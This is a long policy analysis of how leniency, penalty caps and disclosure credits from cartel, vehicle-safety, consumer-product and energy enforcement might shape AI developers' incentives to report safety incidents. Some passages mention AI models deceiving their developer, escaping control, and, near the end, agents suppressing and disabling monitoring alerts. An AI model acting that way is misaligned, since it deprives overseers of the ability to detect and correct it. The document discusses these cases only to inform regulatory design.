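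Suppose two companies run a cartel that is worth another $20 million in profit to each of them. The fine is $50 million, and the authority has a 20 per cent chance of finding the cartel without a report. If neither company reports, each expects to gain $10 million. If one reports, both lose the profit, but only the other pays the fine. Leaving damages aside, a company does better by reporting if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its partner is about to report.

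The authority's own investigations strengthen this fear. If the authority had no chance of finding the cartel itself, a company would report only if it thought the chance of betrayal was above two in seven. The Justice Department's paper therefore treats investigations as a necessary part of a leniency programme.

### The 1993 reform in the United States

The Justice Department had offered leniency since the 1970s, but prosecutors kept considerable discretion and few companies applied. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the department wasn't already investigating. It also allowed immunity in some cases after an investigation had begun, and protected the directors, officers and employees who came forward with their company.

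The department received one application in 1992 and about one a month by 2003, according to *For the Defense*, a magazine for defence lawyers. That is roughly a twelvefold rise, but *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta 2023), a background note for the OECD, cites a department official's figure of twentyfold. Because there were so few applications before the reform, the multiple depends heavily on the starting point. Lapenta also points out that criminal enforcement against cartels was becoming tougher at the time, so the new terms may not explain the whole rise.

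More applications do not prove that there were fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, searched all federal cartel charges from 1985 to 2005 for evidence that cartels had declined. Discoveries jumped immediately after the reform, then quickly fell back to their earlier level. The jump remained after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the antitrust division's budget and the size of fines.

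How far discoveries fall after the initial jump matters as much as the jump itself, because it can show whether fewer cartels are forming. Suppose 20 cartels form each year, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of being discovered and a 10 per cent chance of collapsing unnoticed. About 100 cartels will exist at any time, and the authority will discover 10 a year. If a reform doubles the chance of discovery, the authority will find 20 in the first year. Discoveries will then decline to about 13 a year as the number of cartels shrinks. They will return to 10 only if fewer cartels form, in this case 15 a year instead of 20.

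Miller found the evidence consistent with leniency both exposing cartels and deterring new ones. Miller had to infer the number of hidden cartels from the ones that came to light, which weakens this conclusion.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because researchers can see every cartel that players form. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), players set prices under different enforcement rules. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher prices in the ones that formed, because players reported cheats to punish them, even though the reporter was fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that survived were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when players could earn a reward for reporting, according to the final version (2012).

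Bigoni and colleagues also let players report before their rivals saw their prices. Players who undercut the cartel usually reported it at the same time, to make sure they got immunity.

### What a confessing company still owes

American law lets a cartel's victims claim three times their losses, and any member can be liable for the whole amount. Until 2004, both rules applied to successful leniency applicants too. The surge in applications after 1993 therefore came while confessing companies faced very large damages that the Justice Department could not waive.

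This is good evidence that other liability does not always undo an offer of immunity. But the American offer also protected the managers deciding whether to report, who could otherwise have gone to prison because price-fixing is a crime. Forgiving a developer's fine under the state AI acts would give its managers no such protection.

In 2004 Congress limited what a successful applicant owes if it helps the victims with their case. The applicant pays only the actual loss on its own sales, not three times the loss, and the other cartel members have to cover the rest. The table shows why this matters, using three hypothetical companies that each overcharged their customers by $100 million and each face a $50 million fine. In this example, reporting always leads to a successful lawsuit, and the companies share damages equally if the authority finds the cartel itself.

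| Rule on damages | Company that reports pays | Silent company pays if the cartel comes to light | Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damages | $0 | $50 million | Any |
| Actual losses, shared equally | $100 million | $150 million | 67% |
| Triple losses, no protection | $300 million | $350 million | 86% |
| Triple losses, but the reporter owes only its own customers' losses | $100 million | $350 million | 29% |
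| Actual losses, which the other members pay first | $0 | $150 million | Any |

The second row is close to the European position. *On Leniency, Damages and Deterrence* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2015) explains that the EU's 2014 directive on damages normally frees the immune company from paying other members' customers and stops claimants from using its confession in court. But the company still owes its own customers, and it must pay the others if the remaining members can't. European claimants generally recover only their actual losses, so a company that stays silent would owe its customers about the same amount, and the only reward for reporting is the forgiven fine.

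Buccirossi, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Leniency and Damages*, argue that damages and leniency conflict because of how legislators wrote the rules. They favour a rule like the one in the last row of the table, which Hungary adopted in 2009. It required an immune company to pay victims only if the other cartel members could not. Victims could still recover in full, and damages made it more expensive to stay silent but not to confess. They argue that larger damages would therefore strengthen leniency under such a rule.

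The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's calculation. Damages that follow from a report count toward R, the other costs of reporting, and damages that follow from exposure count toward S. The decision depends on the difference between R and the expected value of S, so a large liability can encourage reporting if the company owes much less of it after coming forward.

### Why applications fell after 2015

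Leniency applications fell by 65 per cent between 2015 and 2021 across the 51 jurisdictions with complete data, and by 58 per cent in OECD countries, according to Lapenta. The fall was about as large in Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. A later OECD review, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*, gives yearly changes up to 2024, excluding the United States. The figures below convert those changes to an index with 2015 set at 100.

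| Year | Applications (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2017 | 75 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 67 |
| 2020 | 36 |
| 2021 | 41 |
| 2022 | 50 |
| 2023 | 79 |
| 2024 | 63 |

The partial recovery fits OECD (2025), which counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. The number fell by a fifth the following year.

Many lawyers and business groups blame damages claims for the fall in leniency applications. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline* lists follow-on lawsuits among the costs that have greatly reduced applications, and Business at OECD, a lobby group, has made a similar argument. An immune company is also an easy target for claimants because it has little reason to appeal against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it before it does against the other cartel members. MAN, a truck maker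 that escaped a fine by exposing a cartel, still faces damages awards in Spain.

Spagnolo and Marvao (2023) add in *Leniency Inflation* that European authorities had begun to reduce fines for many members of a cartel, and sometimes all of them, which weakens the race to report first. They argue that this, together with poor protection from damages and the secrecy of leniency statements, may have reduced the number of cartel convictions.

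The timing only partly supports the damages explanation. EU countries wrote the 2014 directive into national law over the following few years, and applications fell in most of the nine countries that Lapenta examined, but in some of them the fall had started earlier. An OECD column in Competition Policy International (2022) noted that applications had dropped just as sharply in the United States, where victims had been able to sue for decades. The later recovery in applications also fits the explanation poorly. It came just as European courts began awarding cartel damages much more often, according to Competition Law Insight.

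Some American lawyers point to stricter US rules as a reason for the fall in leniency applications. Since 2022 a company has had to report promptly once its legal representatives learn of the cartel. Mondaq's *US DOJ Tests New Approaches to Boost Cartel Enforcement Revival Efforts* considers whether this requirement deterred applicants, but the requirement came too late to explain a worldwide fall that began in 2016.

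Another possibility is that there are fewer cartels to report. The Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, and the OECD review suggests that record fines in those years may have deterred other companies. Lapenta thinks this is too optimistic, because studies of Europe and the United States suggest that the share of cartels that stay hidden has been high and fairly stable for decades. Cartels may also have become better at hiding. In the four years after Australia introduced prison sentences for price-fixing in 2009, its competition authority received fewer leniency applications, perhaps because cartel members had more to lose and policed one another more strictly.

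Weaker detection is another likely cause of the decline. Between 2006 and 2017, all but two of the Commission's cartel investigations began with an immunity applicant. If an authority relies on confessions and stops looking for cartels itself, companies that stay silent are less likely to be caught. Economic models by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang show that leniency can increase the number of cartels if it draws enough staff away from other cases. In 2020, when the pandemic cut surprise inspections by 64 per cent, applications fell by 46 per cent. Other things changed that year, but the fall is consistent with the finding that polluters disclosed less when nobody inspected them. Lapenta concludes that no single cause explains the decline.

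### Experiments that add damages to a forgiven fine

Two experiments isolate the effect of damages. Bodnar and colleagues put 192 students into groups of three sellers, who could agree on prices and then report the agreement. Halfway through, most groups learned that cartel members might also have to pay damages, which grew with each round the cartel lasted. Some groups could exchange only price proposals, while others could chat freely.

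Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, paired 118 students as sellers who could chat for a minute each round. Damages covered only the round in which the cartel was exposed. They tested three rules: both sellers shared the damages, a seller who hadn't reported paid everything, or a public fund paid the reporter's share.

| Experiment and rule | Cartel members who reported | Rounds with a cartel |
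|---|---|---|
| Bodnar, price proposals only, no damages | 46% | 24% |
| Bodnar, price proposals only, damages | 30% | 6% |
| Bodnar, free chat, no damages | 10% | 33% |
| Bodnar, free chat, damages | 0% | 16% |
| Brisset and Peterlé, no damages | 30% | 27% |
| Brisset and Peterlé, shared damages | 11% | 48% |
| Brisset and Peterlé, silent seller pays all | 13% | 59% |
| Brisset and Peterlé, public fund pays for reporter | 18% | 35% |

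Reporting fell in every comparison, though the drops in the first experiment could have been due to chance. When damages were added, players formed fewer cartels in the first experiment but more in the second, perhaps because they trusted partners who had less reason to confess.

The two experiments also gave different results on the remedy that Buccirossi and colleagues recommend. Bodnar and colleagues found that protecting the first reporter from damages removed the conflict. In the second experiment, making the silent seller pay everything barely increased reporting. Either seller could report, even after an investigation had begun, so a player who confessed could not count on escaping payment. Students playing for about €13 or €25 are a rough stand-in for a company's board.

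### Who could report an AI developer first

A frontier developer usually has no partner in its violation. In the two-company cartel example, a company that did not fear betrayal would stay silent and expect to gain $10 million. A disclosure credit for developers would therefore lack the pressure that makes cartel leniency work, unless somebody else might report first. The Justice Department wants to add "more players to the game" in cartel cases too, including employees, customers and suppliers.

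Employees are the most promising substitute for a cartel member that confesses, because they can see incidents that never leave the company. But a cartel member that confesses avoids its own fine while its rivals still pay theirs. An engineer faces no fine under the state AI acts, and may lose a job and the value of any shares by reporting. Legal protection is also narrower than in antitrust, where a 2020 federal law covers employees, contractors and agents who report criminal cartels.

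Rewards could make up for some of this. JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* describes an American programme that can pay informants up to 30 per cent of an antitrust fine above $1 million. The programme made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. In California, a frontier developer's maximum fine for one concealed incident is $1 million, which would not exceed that threshold. Even without the threshold, 30 per cent of the fine would be $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer. If courts counted violations by the day, a percentage reward could also tempt an informant to wait while the fine grew.

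Victims can force a disclosure when an incident reaches them, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI, but they can't report a model that deceives its developer inside the company's own systems. Users can't either, because they see only released models. Auditors can examine internal records, but an annual visit, which only Illinois will require, puts little pressure on a company deciding what to do within 72 hours. The threat that someone else will report is therefore strongest for incidents that cause visible harm outside the company and weakest for hidden ones that a state would learn about only from the developer.

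Full immunity would also weaken deterrence more for a lone developer than for a cartel member. If one member of a five-company cartel goes free, the other four still pay, but freeing a lone developer would remove the entire penalty for its underlying violations. A state could not copy the Hungarian rule either, because there are no other offenders to compensate the victims. The American rule would be easier to adapt, since it makes a silent company pay a multiple of what a confessing one owes.

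A credit would have to cover more than the fines in the frontier AI acts. Suppose a Californian developer has three underlying violations worth $1 million each, and a report would also lead to a $250 million penalty under the unfair competition law. If the state forgave only the $3 million, the developer would pay $250 million after reporting, or $254 million if it stayed silent and the state found out. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection was above 98 per cent. If the state also halved the $250 million penalty, reporting would be cheaper at any chance above 49 per cent.

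California's attorney general can sue under both laws, and so could offer a reduction that covers both. An antitrust authority can't offer its applicants a reduction that covers damages, because those belong to the victims. But the attorney general could not bind other states or private claimants, so a developer whose incident injured people would still have to expect their lawsuits.

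## Cars, consumer products and energy: late-reporting penalties with and without a cap

A carmaker that discovers a dangerous fault is in much the same position as a frontier developer, because it usually has no partner who might confess first. American law requires the carmaker to tell the government within days and allows fines if it doesn't. Makers and sellers of household products have a similar duty. In both industries, Congress capped the fine for each violation and the total for a "related series" of violations, roughly those that stem from one problem.

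Energy companies can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day, with no overall cap. But their regulator, like the EPA, is more lenient toward companies that report their own breaches.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

A carmaker has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, after it determines that a vehicle has a safety defect. General Motors took far longer to report an ignition switch defect that could stall a moving car and disable its airbags. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) reported that the fault affected 2.6 million Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars and was linked to 13 deaths and 31 crashes. GM admitted it had known of the problem for more than ten years.

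In May 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million, which its consent order with NHTSA described as the maximum for a related series of violations. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*, this was the largest civil penalty that had ever resulted from an NHTSA recall investigation.

Each vehicle counts as a separate violation under the law. The maximum was $7,000 per violation at the time, so a defect in 5,000 cars was enough to reach the cap. Beyond that point, neither more cars nor a longer delay could increase the fine. GM's fine came to about $13 per affected car, or less than $10,000 per day of a ten-year delay.

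The cap matters because a carmaker that reports a defect has to pay for the repairs. Suppose repairing 2.6 million cars costs $100 each, or $260 million. If the company hides the defect, it pays nothing unless the defect is exposed, in which case it pays for the repairs plus the fine. With a maximum fine of $35 million and no other losses, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 88 per cent.

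Congress raised the cap the year after GM's settlement, in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, and NHTSA (2016) wrote the new amounts into its rules. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum is now $27,874 per vehicle and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations, according to the online federal regulations (eCFR, *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*). With that cap, the company in the example would save money by reporting if the chance of exposure were above 65 per cent. With no cap, the maximum fine for 2.6 million cars would be $72 billion, and reporting would be cheaper at almost any chance of exposure. No court would impose such a sum, so the company's managers would have to guess at a realistic fine.

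The cap was $925,000 in 1999, according to NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (1999). Congress raised it in 2000 and again before the GM case, and it is now about 150 times the 1999 figure.

GM's settlement also included a fine of $7,000 for each day from April 4, 2014 until the company gave NHTSA a report on its internal investigation. NHTSA used a capped sum to punish GM's past delay in reporting, and a daily fine to get a document it was still waiting for. A daily fine is better suited to the second purpose because the company knows what it has to do to stop the fine from growing.

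The cap did not limit everything GM might owe. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* pointed out that the agreement settled only this one penalty and left GM and its employees open to other civil claims and to prosecution. As with the larger consumer-law claims against AI developers, a company's lawyers would have had to consider much more than the reporting fine.

### Household products

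Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" when they have information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product could be seriously dangerous. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, as CPSC's *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty* (2016) explains. A company must report even if it isn't sure that the product is defective. This standard is close to the "reasonable belief" standard in the New York and Illinois AI acts.

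Each product involved counts as a separate violation. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum at $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations from January 2022, so 143 products reach the cap. Under the U.S. Code, the commission must adjust both amounts for inflation every five years, and the next change is due in January 2027.

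Congress raised this cap from about $1.8 million to $15 million in a 2008 law. But no settlement with the commission exceeded $5 million until 2016, according to Baker McKenzie's *CPSC Signals Civil Penalties Will Reach New Heights* (2016). A company that judged its risk by what others had paid would therefore have seen little change for almost seven years after the higher cap took effect.

Penalties since then have come much closer to the cap. Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* counts at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately. Two cases from 2026 show how long companies delayed reporting while facing penalties of this size.

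The first concerned Clorox, which makes Pine-Sol cleaning products. In early 2019 its microbiologists wrote a report on bacteria in storage tanks and finished products. The company tried to reduce the contamination but did not tell the commission promptly, and the recall came only in October 2022. In January 2026 it agreed to pay $14.15 million (CPSC, *Clorox Agrees to Pay $14.15 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026). According to the settlement papers (CPSC, 2026), the affected production was 37 million units, so the penalty was about 38 cents per unit.

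The second concerned treadmills that could speed up or stop without warning. Between March 2018 and October 2022 the seller, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese company Johnson Health Tech, received at least 874 reports of the fault, including 71 of injuries. It changed production twice in 2021 to reduce the danger, but customers kept reporting incidents. The company did not immediately report the fault to the commission. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) announced a settlement at 98 per cent of the current cap.

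In both cases the company worked on the fault and kept quiet about it. An AI developer could easily do the same if its engineers patched the weakness that let a model escape control and its managers then persuaded themselves that there was nothing left to report.

Johnson Health Tech had paid penalties for late reporting twice before. Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* lists a $500,000 penalty in 2004 over treadmill control panels, paid jointly with Horizon Fitness, and CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty* (2015) covers the second. The later treadmill complaints began less than three years after that second penalty. This history gives reason to doubt that New York's higher rate for subsequent violations will change a company's habits, though the second penalty may still have been small despite being six times the first.

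The commission's acting chairman, Feldman (2026), said in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* that the commission was turning to compliance monitors where fines alone were not enough. Johnson Health Tech must now appoint a product safety official, audit itself every year and send the commission sworn reports for three years. These requirements make the commission more likely to detect the next violation, which a larger fine could not do.

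### Gree and its executives

The only criminal cases under the consumer product law's reporting duty concern dehumidifiers that caught fire. Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold about 2.5 million of them in the United States. The companies began learning of the fires in July 2012, according to the statement of facts in Gree (2021), the manufacturer's agreement with prosecutors. Recall notices eventually linked the machines to more than 450 fires.

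In 2016 Gree agreed to pay $15.45 million, and *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* (2016) notes that it was the first company to reach the legal maximum. Besides reporting late, Gree was also accused of using a safety certification mark without permission and misleading the commission's staff during the investigation, according to *Statement of Commissioner Marietta S. Robinson on the Gree Dehumidifiers Civil Penalty* (2016). The cap kept the commission from charging much more for any of these alleged violations.

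Criminal prosecutors could seek more than the civil maximum. In October 2021 three Gree companies accepted a $91 million criminal resolution, the first corporate criminal enforcement under the Consumer Product Safety Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. Caixin Global's *Gree Fined $91 Million for Waiting a Year to Tell U.S. Regulators* (2021) explained that this total included the 2016 civil penalty, so the new money came to about $76 million. Gree told investors that it had paid in full and that the payments would not affect its results for the year, so the company could easily absorb even a sum five times the civil maximum.

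Charley Loh, the chief executive of Gree's American importer, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer, knew by September 2012 of several reports that Gree dehumidifiers could catch fire, but they kept selling them for at least six months without telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A jury convicted them in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Both have appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). In Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025), a defence lawyer complained that the Chinese parent company had escaped with a deferred prosecution deal while the two Americans went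 to prison.

The consumer product law puts the duty to report on individual directors, officers and agents as well as on the company, and makes a knowing and wilful failure to report a felony. The penalty clauses in the state AI acts apply only to the company. Because a company can't easily pass a prison sentence on to its shareholders, the threat of prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine for the people who decide whether to report. It could also backfire, as Australia's prison sentences for price-fixing may have done.

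### Energy companies that report themselves

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity and gas markets. Companies that self-report to FERC usually do so voluntarily, and they are admitting that they broke a rule, such as one on how a power station must offer its electricity for sale. The energy regime is therefore a good guide to whether companies will admit violations under an uncapped daily fine, though a poor one to how they report safety hazards.

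FERC's penalty guidelines start from a base amount and adjust it for the company's culpability. Senior managers' involvement and past violations raise the penalty, while a good compliance programme, self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility lower it. According to FERC's annual enforcement report (2025), a company with the best possible culpability score can cut the base penalty by as much as 95 per cent. Self-reporting alone would not earn the whole reduction.

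In the year to September 2025, FERC's enforcement staff received 153 self-reports and closed 132 of them (86 per cent), leaving 21 pending at the end of the year. They also closed 31 reports from earlier years, for a total of 163.

FERC does not publish the exact share of self-reports that ended without a penalty. It received about 731 over the five years to 2025 and says it closed the "vast majority" without further action, mainly because the company had corrected the problem and had either caused no material harm or agreed to remedy it. Crowell & Moring found that none of FERC's public settlements in 2025 arose from a self-report, so the share of self-reports that led to a penalty was probably close to zero. The firm's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show* also says that all 153 of the 2025 matters closed without a penalty, which can't be right because 21 were pending.

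Most of the reports FERC describes involved mistakes. One utility posted a file of error messages in January 2020 in place of some required data, and nobody noticed until an employee tried to open it in 2025. The utility posted the right data the same day. A power producer overstated its output for several years because of faulty metering, and repaid the money. More than half of the year's reports (79) came from the organisations that run regional grids and markets, and many of these concerned minor breaches of their own rules.

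The companies that FERC caught by other means paid more, although usually far less than the daily maximum allowed. FERC's 13 settlements that year brought in $22.84 million in civil penalties, averaging about $1.8 million each. Skye, a gas pipeline company, paid $45,000 after admitting that it had charged fees on five pipeline segments without approved rates for nearly two years. At more than $1 million a day, the maximum penalty would have been hundreds of millions of dollars.

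There are exceptions. In December 2024 FERC proposed a $722 million penalty against American Efficient, a company it accuses of taking payments for energy savings that never happened. That is about four-fifths of all the civil penalties FERC had agreed in settlements since 2007. FERC also proposed penalties against Rover, a pipeline builder, and in one of those cases told a judge to determine how many violations occurred and on how many days. Rover challenged the procedure in court before the hearing began, and by late 2025 nobody had determined either number.

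FERC's figures cast some doubt on the claim that uncapped daily fines stop companies from reporting. Companies and grid operators filed about 146 self-reports a year, even though any one of them could in theory have led to an enormous fine. They had good reason to expect leniency, because FERC publishes examples every year of the cases it closes and why. But as with EPA's Audit Policy, the reports are mostly about minor matters, and the figures don't show how many serious breaches went unreported.

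### Comparing the three regimes

| | Cars | Consumer products | Energy markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company reports | A safety defect | A possible hazard | Its own breach of a rule |
| Deadline | Five working days | 24 hours | None fixed for most self-reports |
| Maximum fine | $27,874 per vehicle | $120,000 per product | Over $1 million per violation per day |
| Cap on a related series | $139.4 million | $17.15 million | None |
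| Longest delay described above | More than ten years | About four and a half years | Not comparable |
| Penalties described above | $35 million | $14.15 million to $16.875 million in 2026 | None for nearly all self-reports |

The evidence can't support an argument against caps, even though companies appear to have gone long periods without reporting under the two capped regimes and reported their own violations steadily under the uncapped one.

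Report counts measure different things in different industries. A carmaker or treadmill seller may report a defect without having broken any rule, so its yearly total would mostly reflect how many defects there were, whereas FERC's 153 is a count of admitted violations. The delays also differ. Clorox and Johnson Health Tech knew something was wrong and waited, while the utility with the unreadable file reported an error it had only just found. In the cases of long delay, the regulator eventually learned the truth and imposed a penalty. The commission had no penalty to announce when a company reported a faulty product within 24 hours.

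The regulators also differ greatly in how much they can see. Grid operators receive generators' offers and pay the generators, so they hold much of the data that would reveal a breach. Treadmill buyers complain about falls, though perhaps only to the company. Incidents inside an AI developer's systems are even harder for outsiders to see.

The industries also differ in ways other than the cap. Energy companies face no penalty cap, get a published reduction for reporting, and deal constantly with their regulator. Any of these could explain why they report their own violations.

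A cap may also work differently for AI. Selling a product with an unknown defect is not usually a violation in itself, so a company that reports the defect promptly pays for the recall but owes no fine. The cap therefore mainly limits the fine for failing to report on time, and lowering it can only make reporting less attractive. A cap in the state AI acts could also limit fines for underlying violations, so its effect on reporting would depend on which fines it covered.

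The capped laws also allow much larger penalties for a single concealed event. A seller of defective treadmills can face $17.15 million and a carmaker $139 million, compared with $1 million or $3 million under the AI acts if a court counts the failure to report as one violation.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect of a cap

No study appears to have isolated a penalty cap's effect on how readily companies report, and the environmental and cartel research did not test it.

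A researcher could use the history of these two caps for such a study by measuring the time between the first complaint a company receives about a product and its report, before and after Congress raised a cap. But when Congress raised the car safety cap after the GM case, it raised the maximum fine per vehicle in proportion, so it still takes about 5,000 cars to reach the cap. If the maximum per vehicle had stayed the same, recalls too small to reach the cap would have made a natural comparison group. Publicity about the GM deaths may also have made other carmakers report sooner. For consumer products, the commission waited a long time to use its higher cap, which would blur any before-and-after comparison.

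Congress may soon provide a better test. In August 2026 five senators introduced the *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026*, and two House members introduced a companion bill on November 20. The Senate bill would remove the cap on penalties for a related series of violations and raise the fine for each violation from $100,000 to $250,000 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The sponsors argue that the current limits are too low to worry companies worth billions. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) says heavier penalties lead companies to invest in safety, and cites the Clorox and Johnson Health Tech settlements. In the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026), her co-sponsor Kevin Mullin says the change would encourage transparency. Neither document cites research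 on the effect of the cap. The two settlements are decent evidence that a limit of $15 million to $17 million did not make those companies report, but they can't show what a higher limit would have done.

Under the bill, the maximum penalty for a defect in 2.5 million dehumidifiers would be $625 billion, which no company would take seriously. A company's expected fine would depend on how the commission used its discretion. Feldman has said he wants penalties to be predictable and to reflect the gravity of the violation, the risk to consumers, and the company's size and record. If the commission published a penalty scale, as FERC does, a company could estimate its fine even without a cap.

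If Congress passes the bill, researchers could compare how quickly companies report dangerous products before and after it takes effect. Carmakers could serve as a comparison group because their cap would stay in place.

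## Penalty designs compared on the same example

Until researchers measure the effect of a cap, legislators who want to redesign the penalties have to reason from examples. They can compare designs more easily by applying each one to the same invented case.

A large developer has broken ten promises in its published framework when it discovers a critical safety incident. If it reports the incident, officials will find all ten breaches. If it stays silent, the state has a 20 per cent chance of finding out anyway, in which case a court would count the silence as one more violation. Every violation carries the same fine, f, and there are no other costs.

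Under the basic calculation, reporting costs the developer 10f, while staying silent costs 2.2f on average, which is 20 per cent of eleven fines. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the developer saves an average of $7.8 million by staying silent.

At least for a developer that expects an incident to follow, breaking the ten promises costs as much as the cheaper of the two choices, which is 2.2f under the current acts. If each fine is $1 million and keeping the promises would cost $1.5 million, the developer will keep them, because breaking them would cost $2.2 million. It would break them if a new design lowered that cost to $1 million (1f).

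| Design | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice, and price of the ten breaches | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current acts, silence counted once | 10f | 2.2f | Silence, 2.2f | 91% |
| One count for a promptly reported incident | 1f | 2.2f | Reporting, 1f | 9% |
| Silence counted daily for 60 days | 10f | 14f | Reporting, 10f | 14% |
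| Half off for reporting | 5f | 2.2f | Silence, 2.2f | 45% |
| 80 per cent off for reporting | 2f | 2.2f | Reporting, 2f | 18% |
| Cap of 5f on every total | 5f | 1f | Silence, 1f | Never |
| Cap of 2f for reporters only | 2f | 2.2f | Reporting, 2f | 18% |
| Half off for reporting, silence counted as 20 violations | 5f | 6f | Reporting, 5f | 17% |

### Why some designs work and others don't

Charging a promptly reported incident as one violation makes reporting comfortably cheaper than not reporting, but it cuts what the developer pays for the ten breaches by more than half. The developer would even pay less than the 2f it could expect to pay with no reporting law (a 20 per cent chance of ten fines). The rule should cover only breaches that the report describes and that are connected to the incident. Otherwise, a developer could report one incident to settle unrelated breaches for a single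 fine.

Counting silence by the day raises the cost of the breaches from 2.2f to 10f, but reporting becomes cheaper than silence only if the silence lasts long enough for the court to count more than 40 violations for it. A developer that expected the state to find out within a month, or not at all, would still not report. Legislators could avoid this by setting one fixed fine for concealment, which would have to exceed 40f. At $1 million per violation, that is $40 million, more than twice the cap for hiding a dangerous household product but less than a third of the cap for carmakers.

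Daily counting also discourages a developer from reporting late. On the sixtieth day of silence, a report would cost it 70f for certain, while continued silence would cost 14f on average, and that average would rise by only 0.2f a day. A better rule would count the days only when someone else exposes the incident, and charge a late but voluntary report as one violation. Reporting on the sixtieth day would then cost the developer 11f, less than the 14f it could expect to pay by staying silent.

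Halving the fines does not make reporting cheaper, because 5f is still more than 2.2f. Reporting is cheaper only if the developer pays less than 22 per cent of the fines. Even the 75 per cent reduction that EPA offers companies that find a violation without an audit would fall just short. An 80 per cent reduction is enough, and it lowers the cost of the breaches only slightly, from 2.2f to 2f.

Under this design, though, reporting costs the developer only 0.2f less than staying silent. That is $200,000 at California's maximum penalty, and a few weeks of lawyers' time could easily cost more.

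The cap of 5f on every total removes the extra penalty for silence, and a lower cap would not help. A cap that applies only to developers that report avoids this problem, but a developer that planned to report could then break any number of promises for a penalty of 2f.

Combining a moderate reduction for reporting with a heavier fine for silence works better than either alone. If reporting halves the fine and silence counts as 20 violations, the developer reports and pays more than twice what it pays today for the ten breaches.

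### When the developer has broken fewer promises, or more

The results depend on the number of breaches, and ten was an arbitrary choice. The next table changes only that number, keeping the chance of detection at 20 per cent. Each cell gives the cheaper choice, followed by the cost of reporting and the average cost of silence.

| Broken promises | One count for a reported incident | Silence counted for 60 days | 80 per cent off for reporting | Cap of 2f for reporters |
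|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silence (1f, 0.4f) | Reporting (1f, 12.2f) | Reporting (0.2f, 0.4f) | Silence (1f, 0.4f) |
| 3 | Silence (1f, 0.8f) | Reporting (3f, 12.6f) | Reporting (0.6f, 0.8f) | Silence (2f, 0.8f) |
| 10 | Reporting (1f, 2.2f) | Reporting (10f, 14f) | Reporting (2f, 2.2f) | Reporting (2f, 2.2f) |
| 36 | Reporting (1f, 7.4f) | Silence (36f, 19.2f) | Reporting (7.2f, 7.4f) | Reporting (2f, 7.4f) |

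The single count and the cap for reporters are meant to reward honesty, but they do nothing for a developer with one or three breaches and help the developer with 36 the most. Daily counting, by contrast, fails for the developer with the worst record. The 80 per cent reduction works in every row because it leaves 20 per cent of the penalty, which matches the 20 per cent chance of detection. If that chance were 10 per cent, the reduction would fail in every row except the first, where reporting and concealing would cost the same.

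### Rules that the tables leave out

The tables assume that a report always leads officials to prove all ten breaches. A state could weaken that link by barring the attorney general from using a report as evidence. If the bar also covered everything officials learned by following up on the report, they would have only their original 20 per cent chance of proving the breaches. Reporting would then cost 2f, slightly less than silence. If the bar covered only the report itself, officials would still know where to look. If that raised their chance of proving the breaches to 60 per cent, reporting would cost 6f and the developer would stay silent.

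The case against OpenAI illustrates the fear behind such rules. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes how Attorney General Rob Bonta used the company's own disclosures in his complaint, including an October report that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had published that report voluntarily, so a rule covering only legally required reports would not have protected it.

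Confidentiality does not change the figures in the tables, because they include only fines, but it matters when reporting saves a developer little. If publicity would cost a reporting developer even half of one fine, the 80 per cent reduction would be enough to make reporting worthwhile only if the reporting channel were confidential.

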